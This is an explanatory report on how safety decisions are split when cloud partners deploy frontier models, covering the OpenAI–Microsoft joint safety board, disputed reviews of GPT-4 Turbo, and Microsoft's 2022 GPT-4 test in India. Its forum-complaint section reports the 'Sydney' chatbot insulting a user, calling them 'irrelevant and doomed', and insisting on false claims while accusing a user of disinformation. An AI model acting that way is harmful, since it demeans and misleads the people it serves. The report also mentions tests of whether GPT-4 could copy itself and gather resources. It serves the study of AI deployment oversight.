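# Split control when a cloud partner deploys a frontier developer's AI models

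## What the developer and the cloud partner each control

A frontier developer trains the most capable general AI models. Examples are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These firms often bring their models to the public with the help of a cloud partner, a company that runs the models on its own infrastructure and offers them to users or business customers. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, and sells access to them on its cloud platform, Azure. Amazon sells access to models from both developers through a service called Bedrock.

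Keeping a frontier model safe requires many decisions, including how much testing is enough, which requests to block and which customers to cut off. A firm that trains, hosts and sells its own model makes all of them itself. When a cloud partner deploys the model, the decisions are split between two organisations, and the one that knows the model best may not be the one that monitors its use. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) calls this dispersed control. The paper represents a supply chain as a graph, with models and datasets as points and an arrow from each component to whatever another organisation builds on it. Control over a component is dispersed when a change further up the chain alters the component's behaviour in a way its owner cannot reverse. This definition covers only problems that pass downstream, as when a developer updates a model and the partner's product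 breaks. With frontier models, problems that pass upstream matter at least as much, because a partner with its own copy may be able to change or release a model in a way the developer cannot undo.

### Three arrangements

What each firm can do depends on who holds the weights, who sees the traffic and who has the contract with the user. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Traffic is the prompts users send and the answers, or completions, they get back.

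A partner product is an application that the cloud partner builds and runs on the developer's model. Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in early 2023, ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a submission to the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, lists the measures Microsoft added around the model: filters that could stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, a "metaprompt" of standing instructions to the model, a cap on the number of exchanges in one session, and a gradual release. OpenAI helped red-team the underlying model, attacking it to find weaknesses, but Microsoft describes the filters, instructions and cap as its own measures. Users of such a product deal with Microsoft, which receives their traffic. Microsoft (2024) assured organisations that use its Copilot assistants that their data would not be used to train foundation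 models. Public sources do not show how much OpenAI learned from the conversations of ordinary Bing users.

A hosted model is the developer's model sold to business customers through the partner's platform. The customer builds its own application on the model, so the person typing the prompt may have no contract with either the developer or the cloud partner. On Azure, according to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation, Microsoft hosts the models in its own environment, separate from ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services, and does not make prompts or completions available to OpenAI. Microsoft's filters check each request as the model answers it. Separate software looks for patterns of abuse over time and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review. AI models review the sample by default, and authorised Microsoft employees do so where necessary. If Microsoft approves a customer's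 application for "modified abuse monitoring", it does not store that customer's prompts for abuse review or have employees read them, though automated checks may continue.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, similarly limits the developer's access. AWS's *Data protection* describes a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. After the developer delivers its model, AWS makes a complete, separate copy of the software that runs and trains it. AWS staff own the accounts and the developer cannot access them, so it cannot see the logs or prompts.

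Customers who use OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock buy access from AWS under rules that OpenAI partly wrote. When the models arrived on Bedrock in 2026, InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 organisations could use them without a new supplier, bill or approval process. The models are still "subject to the OpenAI terms", according to AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*.

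The rules on who, if anyone, may read a hosted model's traffic also differ between models on the same platform, and they can change quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Security analysts at Securosis objected that this broke the promise on which AWS had sold the service, and noted that the two firms gave different accounts of where the data would be stored. AWS has since changed the arrangement. Its *Data retention* says that Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but that AWS does the review and does not pass the content on. OpenAI required something different for its GPT-5.6 models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* says that AWS keeps traffic flagged by its classifiers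 (programs that sort text by type of harm) for up to 30 days, for automated checks, and that no AWS operator can read prompts. For two cybersecurity offerings, one of them a model that OpenAI trained specifically for such work, Amazon (2026) goes further and says that no one can access customers' prompts or outputs.

In the remaining arrangement, the developer runs its own service on rented cloud machines, receives the traffic and has the contract with the user. Familiar examples are ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to its models. In a joint statement with OpenAI from before April 2026, Microsoft says that Azure hosts OpenAI's own products and that customers can buy API access from either company. Two customers could therefore send the same question to the same model on Microsoft's machines, and OpenAI could see only the one sent through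 its own API. The developer's weights are stored in the cloud company's data centre, and public sources do not show what stops that company's staff from accessing them. This matters less in Microsoft's case because its rights already cover the weights, as OpenAI (2025) confirmed.

The developer can also supply the application while the cloud partner runs the model it uses. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), customers can set up ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, both OpenAI applications, to use the copy of the model on Bedrock.

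### The control loop

A list of what each company controls needs to be paired with an explanation of how harm occurs. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, provides one in STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older methods treat an accident as a chain of broken parts. In STAMP, a system does harm when nothing keeps it within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries moved the cars while their engines were off, so the cars would not start again in port. The device and the ferries both worked, so neither company would have found a fault by looking only at its own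 equipment.

The theory's basic unit is a control loop, which the Mars Polar Lander illustrates. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors, a known effect that nobody had written into the software's requirements. On Leveson and Thomas's account, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In this loop the software is the **controller**, the party or device that issues commands, and its order to stop the engines is a **control action**. The signal from the legs is **feedback**, the information the controller receives about the system it controls. The software's stored state, "landed", is its **process model**, the controller's representation of the system, which can be right or wrong. The software issued the shutdown command too early because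 its process model was wrong.

Leveson and Thomas apply the same terms to people and organisations, and count law, regulation and company culture among the means of control. For a model hosted on Bedrock, AWS is a controller. Suspending a customer is one of its control actions, flagged traffic is its feedback, and its process model is its understanding of what customers are doing with the model. The developer is also a controller, since it can retrain the model or attach conditions to its sale, but it gets much less feedback. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may compile figures from its classifiers and share them with developers, but not the prompts and outputs behind them. The developer then has only its own tests, some summary statistics and whatever customers or the press tell it. It may form a fairly accurate picture from these, but it can't check that picture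 against the conversations themselves.

Leveson and Thomas argue that just drawing a system's control loops can expose its faults. The drawing may reveal a controller that must act without the feedback it needs, feedback that goes to somebody with no power to use it, or two controllers that can give the same component conflicting orders with no way of noticing. These faults can arise more easily between two firms than inside one, because feedback between firms depends on a contract. Leveson and Thomas also caution that an arrow on the diagram means only that a controller can send a command, not that anybody will obey it. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, accidents frequently involve a wrong process model, and unsafe control actions fall into four types.

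### OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2023

Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and has now invested more than $13 billion in total. Their exclusive arrangement lasted until April 2026 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Under the amended terms, OpenAI may sell through any cloud, and Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in court that the deal had commercial aims from the start, including cloud business and the use of OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's products (Republic World, *'Amateur City'*). OpenAI came to develop its frontier models on Azure supercomputers. In 2021 the two firms set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models above a capability threshold before either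 firm deployed them. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in early 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4 too soon, and that Microsoft went ahead (relayed in Lokmat Times, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, 2023).

The same report contains the best public clue to who inside Microsoft could access the models. Only "a select few teams" had access to OpenAI's code base and weights, according to people familiar with the matter, and some Microsoft researchers complained about the restriction. The sources are anonymous, and the report describes one moment in 2023. If the report is right, the restriction lowered the risk of a leak but also left fewer people able to examine the models independently. The two firms evidently had some rules for access, because *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*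 mentions a report that Microsoft engineers downloaded important OpenAI software without following agreed protocols. What those protocols required is not public.

Microsoft, too, lacked a reliable view of how OpenAI made decisions, despite the size of its investment. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Nadella testified that he repeatedly asked board members what had happened and got no meaningful explanation, although Microsoft had by then built OpenAI's technology deep into its business.

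### Who holds each control action

The table covers a model's life from training to withdrawal. "Inferred" marks an entry based on who operates the service rather than on a published document. "Not shown" marks a point that public sources do not settle. The entries on the joint board describe the process as Microsoft reported it in 2023. The contracts between the firms would settle many of the open points, but they are largely confidential.

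| Control action | Partner product (Bing Chat, Copilot) | Hosted model (Azure, Bedrock) | Developer's own service on rented machines (ChatGPT, OpenAI's API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluate it | Both firms test the model; the partner tests the application | Developer; on Azure, Microsoft also takes part through the joint board. Not shown: what AWS tests before a sale | Developer, with Microsoft taking part through the joint board for OpenAI's models above the threshold |
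| Approve release | Joint board above the threshold, then the partner's own review | Azure: joint board above the threshold. Bedrock: not shown | Developer, with the joint board for OpenAI's models above the threshold |
| Hand over the weights | Developer. Not shown: the agreed protocol | Developer delivers the model; on Bedrock, AWS copies it into closed accounts. Not shown: the procedure on Azure | The service itself needs no handover. Not shown: whether the cloud company's staff can reach the weights |
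| Adapt the model | Partner, at least through its instructions to the model. Not shown: what changes the contract allows | Customer, with the partner's tools; Microsoft rates each fine-tuned (further trained) model as deployable or not | Developer (inferred) |
| Filter prompts and answers | Partner | Partner, on top of refusals trained into the model | Developer (inferred) |
| Monitor use | Partner. Not shown: what the developer sees | Partner; the developer sees no prompts, though AWS may share summary figures | Developer (inferred). Not shown: what the cloud company sees |
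| Suspend a customer | Partner (inferred) | Partner. Not shown: whether the developer can order it | Developer (inferred) |
| Report an incident | Partner; Microsoft takes reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders. Not shown: any duty to tell the developer | Partner; AWS may report child abuse images to the authorities. Not shown: any duty to tell the developer | Developer (inferred). Not shown: any duty to tell the cloud company |
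| Withdraw the model | Partner can close the product (inferred). Not shown: whether the developer can compel it | Partner can stop serving the model (inferred). Not shown: whether the developer can recall it | Developer (inferred). Not shown: when the cloud company may cut off the machines |

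## The joint safety review that was meant to come before release

A release gate is a review that a model must pass before anyone may release it to users. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to create one that would bind them both through the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Most of what outsiders know about its procedure comes from two documents dated 26 October 2023, which the firms wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft (2023) advised reading the two together. They agree on the outline of the process but describe the board's power to stop a release differently.

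### From trigger to approval

According to Microsoft, the two firms had jointly defined "capability thresholds" that trigger a review by the board before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Neither firm's submission gives the thresholds, so readers cannot tell from the submissions whether a particular model should have gone to the board. A threshold could be a score on a set of tests or the amount of computing used in training. A computing threshold would be easier to apply, but it would miss some models, because better algorithms can sharply increase capability without much growth in scale, as OpenAI (2023) noted in its submission.

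A capability threshold is also circular. Microsoft listed "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do, among the review's tasks. But somebody must already have a fair idea of what the model can do to decide whether it needs review. The team that has the new model presumably makes that first estimate, and if the team underrates the model, the board never sees it.

Once a model crosses the threshold, teams from the two firms prepare what Microsoft called "detailed artefacts" for the board. The teams draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI products, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. These documents record how the firms have mapped, measured and managed the risks, terms Microsoft took from a framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Roughly, mapping a risk means identifying it, measuring it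 means finding out how common it is and how well the safeguards work, and managing it means reducing it. The evidence includes adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate", so the firms decide how much testing to do.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4 suggests what such a file might contain. Before the public release, outside specialists tested whether the model could help people make nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to do this, though it sometimes saved several hours of research. Cybersecurity contractors found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. After these tests, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. The Alignment Research Center, which had early access, tested whether the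 model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found early versions ineffective at this.

OpenAI did not say which of these results went to the board, or whether the board could ask for more. If it could not, the board had only the information that the teams preparing the release chose to write down.

The two submissions differ on the decision that follows. OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Under this wording, each firm decides whether to deploy such a model, but its decision takes effect only if the board agrees. OpenAI would need approval to put a new model into ChatGPT, just as Microsoft would to put one into Bing. Microsoft described the same procedure as a "review" and did not mention approval. A review can end in a binding decision or in advice that a firm is free to ignore.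 Since both firms placed the process before release, they probably both meant that deployment required the board's approval, but Microsoft's wording does not commit it to that.

Even as OpenAI describes it, the joint review depends on both firms keeping their word. OpenAI stated that Microsoft was the only outside party to receive the weights of its most powerful models. Once Microsoft has a copy, either firm could run the model without the other's help and release it without the board's approval.

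The board's authority also starts only at deployment. OpenAI explained that the board did not deal with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain scale or capability. A powerful model could therefore be on both firms' machines before the board had considered it.

### Microsoft's own review of the product

After a model passes the joint board, Microsoft reviews it again if it wants to build the model into a product. Microsoft described this as a "subsequent safety review process" that it manages independently. Its staff examine the model as part of the application, along with the safeguards the application adds, and check before release that those safeguards work.

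Before the limited preview of Bing Chat, a multidisciplinary team attacked the application over numerous rounds. Other testers used it without hostile intent, because a chatbot can produce harmful material even when a user doesn't ask for it. Microsoft's testers also repeat their attempts, since a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. The company developed metrics for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to abandon its rules), harmful content and "ungrounded" answers (those with claims the source text does not support). It automated part of the measurement and updates its tests whenever the product or its safeguards change.

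Hard questions could go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council. Its co-chairs in 2023 were Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, so it was a body of senior management rather than an outside check. Microsoft also has an AI Red Team, made up of expert attackers who work independently of the product teams. In October 2023, however, the company was still setting up processes to ensure that the team consistently tested every generative AI product it rated as high-risk.

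If Microsoft reviews the product after the board has reviewed the model, the board must approve a deployment before anyone has finished measuring the safeguards around it. The board may see plans for those safeguards, but the account of the procedure does not mention any. The account also does not describe any way for the results of the product review to reach the board or OpenAI. If Microsoft found a serious fault during the product review, it could apparently decide alone what to do about it.

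Microsoft has less to examine when it hosts a model, because the customer designs the application. Microsoft said it relies on documentation to help customers on its platform use a model responsibly, including a Transparency Note that describes the model's intended uses, limitations and possible biases. Customers can ignore the note, and their applications don't go through the kind of product review that Bing Chat did.

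### What the firms left out

Neither firm named any of the board's members or mentioned including people from outside the two firms. Membership matters because the people who judge a release may also want it to go ahead. Executives responsible for the products would be approving their own plans. Safety staff would be more detached, but might lack the standing to delay a lucrative launch.

The voting rule is also missing, so it is unclear whether either firm has a veto. If each has one, a model is released only when both agree, which makes the joint review at least as strict as either firm's own judgement. If a majority is enough and one firm holds more seats, the other can supply information and argue but cannot block a release. OpenAI's phrase "approves decisions by either party" is compatible with both arrangements.

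A veto in turn needs a rule for resolving deadlock. The obvious course is to refer the dispute to the two chief executives, but they would be deciding a safety question while also managing the firms' dealings over investment, computing capacity and launch dates. The rule also has to keep the model unreleased until the firms agree, because otherwise a disagreement on the board would not stop either firm from releasing it.

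The most important omission in practice is a definition of "deployment". Firms seldom release a model to everyone at once. They may try it on employees, then on a small share of users, then in a preview, before opening it to the public. Microsoft counted the gradual release of Bing Chat among its safety measures because it allowed the company to fix problems while few people were exposed to them. But even a small trial involves real users. If it does not count as a "first release", members of the public may use the model before the board reviews it, and two employees could read the same rule in good faith and disagree about whether it had been broken. Microsoft's 2022 test of an early GPT-4 in Bing in India raises this problem.

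### Conflicting accounts of the board's history

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the firms had established the joint board's processes in 2021. But in 2024 a Microsoft spokesman said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the early 2023 release of Bing Chat, which first brought GPT-4 to the public. The firms may have started with a looser arrangement in 2021 and given the DSB its name and final form only after Bing Chat came out, which would make the two statements compatible. Microsoft's use of the word "processes" would fit that history.

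It would also mean that a different body was in charge in 2022, when the test in India took place. The 2023 submissions describe the DSB and do not mention a predecessor with its own members, threshold or powers. Establishing whether Microsoft broke a rule in India requires first finding out which rule was in force at the time.

The firms also counted the board's cases differently. Microsoft reported that the two firms had put "several frontier models, including GPT-4" through the process. OpenAI, in its submission of the same date, called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". Both may be right if other models went through the process in the seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI released an image generator, DALL-E 3, and a version of GPT-4 that could read images in that period, but it did not link either to the board. Microsoft may instead have included reviews of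 models below the threshold.

If OpenAI's version is exact, no model before GPT-4 had qualified for the review, including the one behind ChatGPT when it appeared in November 2022. GPT-4 would then have been the first real case for the process the firms designed in 2021, and it came when Microsoft was hurrying to release its new search engine. OpenAI said it would use "valuable lessons" from the review in designing its own safety framework, but did not say what those lessons were.

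That first case also bears on the veto question, because OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against launching so soon. If the predecessor body approved the launch and OpenAI had members on it, those members may have consented despite the warning or lacked the power to refuse. Alternatively, the warning may have been about product quality, and OpenAI may never have raised it as a safety objection. This last explanation is the most innocent, and no public evidence rules it out.

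### Who decides whether a model needs review

A lawsuit has since revealed some of the board's inner workings. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns the rival developer xAI, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes his accusation as one of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. On 6 May 2026 the jury in Oakland watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024.

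Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had concluded that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. She confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

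The lawyers had a real question to answer about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go to the board. The model, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a cheaper, updated version of one that had already gone before the board. The trigger Microsoft described applies to a "first release or downstream deployment", and it is arguable whether an improved version of an approved model counts as a first release. A strict reader would send every new version back to the board, while a lenient one would send only models that are clearly more capable.

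Deciding whether a model needs the board's review is itself a control action. It can matter more than the board's verdict, because the board cannot reject a model it never reviews. By Murati's account, Altman's statement would have given her a wrong process model, in which the AI model was exempt from review. She avoided the error because she had a second source of feedback, a lawyer in the same company whom she could ask. A Microsoft executive who heard the same thing from OpenAI would have found it harder to check.

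The board in her testimony has the same name as the joint body, though press reports tend to describe it as OpenAI's own. The firms had described the joint body to the British government less than two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. If it was the same board, people at one firm were deciding whether a review shared by both firms applied. In press accounts, Microsoft took no part in the exchange.

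Murati testified under oath, which gives her account some weight. She also now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had long-standing complaints about Altman, though she insisted that her criticism was entirely about management (Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026)). Similar complaints existed before the lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had gathered about seventy pages of internal messages about Altman's conduct before the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's description of that collection and of notes by another former executive, Dario Amodei. The allegations in them include that Altman was deceptive about safety requirements, but the magazine found no single decisive document in either.

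Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim than Murati. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and the Musk side's paid expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His answer assumed that Molo's claims were true. Murati's reported testimony supports only part of them, since it concerns what Altman told her and does not establish that the model skipped the review.

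Altman testified on 12 May. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. Neither reply addressed what he told Murati about the board. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit as a whole by saying that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor to xAI.

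### What became of the board

OpenAI cautioned in its 2023 submission that the board's role might change, and it soon began to set up its own bodies. In December 2023 it published its first Preparedness Framework, which it had promised in the submission. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a Preparedness Team evaluates the models, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the team's work and recommends how to deploy the models. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can overrule them. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that OpenAI's board of directors can in turn reverse safety decisions.

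In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which at first could only make recommendations to the full board of directors and had 90 days to examine the company's processes and safeguards. After that review, OpenAI made it an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter to oversee safety in both development and deployment (OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*). Its independence is limited because all its members also sit on OpenAI's board (heise's *OpenAI founds independent body*). The same article reports that the members had reviewed OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

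The committee can intervene earlier than the joint board could, because it also oversees development. But it is made up of OpenAI directors, and the Safety Advisory Group answers to OpenAI's management. Both can govern what OpenAI releases or hands over, but neither has evident authority over what Microsoft does with a model once it has one, the part of the problem that only a joint body could address.

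It is not publicly known whether the joint board still meets, and OpenAI did not present either of the newer bodies as its replacement. If the rule still applied as OpenAI described it in 2023, Microsoft would have a say in approving the models that OpenAI now sells through Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon is likely to want that, so OpenAI and Microsoft may have narrowed the arrangement or let it lapse.

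## The 2022 Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly without the joint safety board's approval. Microsoft denied this when a former OpenAI employee raised it in 2024, but later confirmed that the model had run there. Almost everything else known about the test comes from people who saw only part of it. The users did not know which model was answering them, some of the OpenAI staff may have heard about the test second-hand, and one OpenAI director learned of it from an employee in passing.

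### Complaints on a support forum

The earliest trace of the test is a complaint on Microsoft Answers, the company's public support forum. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that a user named Deepa Gupta posted there on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot called "Sidney" (actually Sydney) was misbehaving. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the bot turned rude when Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You cannot report me to anyone", and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Gupta had been swearing at the bot, according to Windows Central, so the user at least partly provoked its hostility.

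The thread grew to include an exchange dated 5 December in which the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter, although Elon Musk had already bought it, and accused the user of spreading disinformation, Futurism reported. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, the user offered a tweet by Musk as proof, and the bot called it a forgery. A second user claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January and reported similar tirades. If the dates are right, members of the public were using the bot for about six weeks. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. The support representative who answered seemed not to understand the complaints and asked whether they concerned Bing, according to Semafor.

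The transcripts are probably genuine, although neither Mollman nor Futurism could verify them. The thread was on Microsoft's site and was dated more than two months before Bing Chat launched in February 2023. Unless someone altered the posts afterwards, a hoaxer would have had to guess both the bot's codename and the manner that made it notorious. But the thread cannot show which model produced the answers, because the users had no way of finding out.

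### Microsoft's explanation in February 2023

Few people noticed the complaints until Bing Chat's behaviour became news. On 20 February 2023 Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping and data firm Nomic, pointed out the thread and suggested that Microsoft had tried the bot in both India and Indonesia. The AI researcher Gary Marcus then publicised the thread. He wrote that he had first thought the exchange was a hoax, because he could not believe Microsoft had known of such behaviour in November and launched anyway.

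Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mollman attributes this statement to Caitlin Roulston, a company spokeswoman. Futurism received a nearly identical statement, except that it put the start of testing at "more than a year ago" and left out India.

In its statement, Microsoft did not quite say that the Indian users had met an older and cruder system than the new Bing, though a reader in 2023 would naturally have concluded that they had. The feature had been in testing for two years and could have run on several models in turn, so the date testing began does not identify the model in use in November 2022. Microsoft also did not say whether "earlier models" meant its own models, older OpenAI models or an early version of GPT-4.

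Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero" complaints of that kind. Semafor reported that he later conceded the team's analysis seemed to have missed a few. Although his original claim was wrong, it shows what a senior manager believed about the trial at the time of the launch.

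### Kokotajlo's allegation and Microsoft's denial

The joint board's involvement became public on 4 June 2024, when the New York Times published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division until that April. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he complained that "some employees" believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. He was reporting what colleagues thought, and did not claim to have examined the model or the board's records.

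Platformer called this the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article and warned that readers hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed. It attributed the thin detail to confidentiality agreements that stopped employees from saying more. Kokotajlo's statement of the same day, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, supports this. When he resigned, OpenAI asked him to sign papers that would have barred him from criticising the company, and he understood that he would lose his vested equity if he refused. He refused anyway, but most people who knew about the test had stronger reasons than he did to keep quiet.

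Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, and he reportedly denied that they had involved any other OpenAI model. This was a much stronger claim than the one made in February 2023. If no OpenAI model had run in India, the joint board would have had nothing to review and Kokotajlo's colleagues would have been mistaken.

Microsoft later reversed this position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says the confirmation came after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, but it may well have come earlier. The Wall Street Journal had reported the test as fact a year before the investigation, and the New Yorker described it without qualification, which would be odd if Microsoft's only statement by then had been a flat denial.

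Madhyamam paraphrases Microsoft's confirmation rather than quoting it, and the paraphrase covers only the use of GPT-4. Microsoft may also have conceded that the test needed the joint board's approval, or it may have maintained that it did not. The claim that the approval was missing therefore rests on accounts from people on OpenAI's side.

### What OpenAI's directors learned

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account in spring 2025, in an excerpt from its reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, the Journal reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint board. OpenAI's own board had not heard about the test. One independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without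 mentioning it.

The New Yorker's investigation, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) dates to 6 April 2026, named the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, an employee took her aside as she was leaving and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. The magazine also quoted Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

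The employee's use of the word "breach" implies that there was a rule to break. This matters because it is uncertain which body was in charge in 2022, since Microsoft has spoken of a predecessor to the joint board. Another episode in Hagey's excerpt also suggests that approval rules existed. In winter 2022, according to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documentation and found that only one of them had been approved, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025). If that is right, a joint body of some kind was already approving or withholding approval for work on GPT-4 at about the time of the Indian test, though its rules may not have covered a limited trial.

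The directors reportedly received a false statement about the enhancements and no statement at all about the India test. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). Both women were on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 and have an interest in showing that they were right to do so. That is a reason to be cautious about their view of his motives, but little reason to doubt that the conversation after the meeting took place.

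### Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell described the test in court on 7 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She was an OpenAI employee when the test took place, having joined in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, which worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She was under oath, unlike Kokotajlo and the people who spoke to the New Yorker, but TechCrunch does not report how she knew.

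Campbell told the court that the model itself posed no huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent. As the technology became more powerful, she said, OpenAI needed "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably". David Schizer, the Musk side's expert witness, similarly said that if something needed a safety review, it had to have one, and that the process was what mattered.

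A reasonable reply is that a small trial exposes few people and can reveal faults that no laboratory test would find. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar point in February 2023, after Bing Chat had alarmed a New York Times columnist in a long conversation. He said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". On this view, a rule that delays every limited trial until a committee has met may also delay the evidence the committee needs.

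But the reply supports a different rule that would allow small trials on stated conditions, and it does not justify one firm making that exception by itself. Campbell also had the benefit of hindsight when estimating the risk as low. Before a review, the people releasing a model have only their own impression of what it can do, and a team that guesses correctly about GPT-4 may guess wrongly about a more capable successor. The model in India was an early version, and it is not publicly known whether it had already received the training in refusing harmful requests that followed the outside specialists' tests.

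Mowshowitz argues that the test had permanent consequences, because it put the idea of Sydney into the text that later models are trained on. The evidence for this is weak. Very few people seem to have noticed the Indian thread before February 2023, and coverage after the public launch would have given later models far more text about Sydney than the test did.

The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The suit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't bear on Campbell's account of the India test.

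### Which model ran, and who knew

Microsoft confirmed, the Journal reported and Campbell testified that an early GPT-4 ran in Bing in India. The New Yorker calls the model "an early version of ChatGPT", but this is probably loose wording, since ChatGPT is OpenAI's own application and the magazine was describing the same incident. The dates of the test and the number of people the model answered remain unknown.

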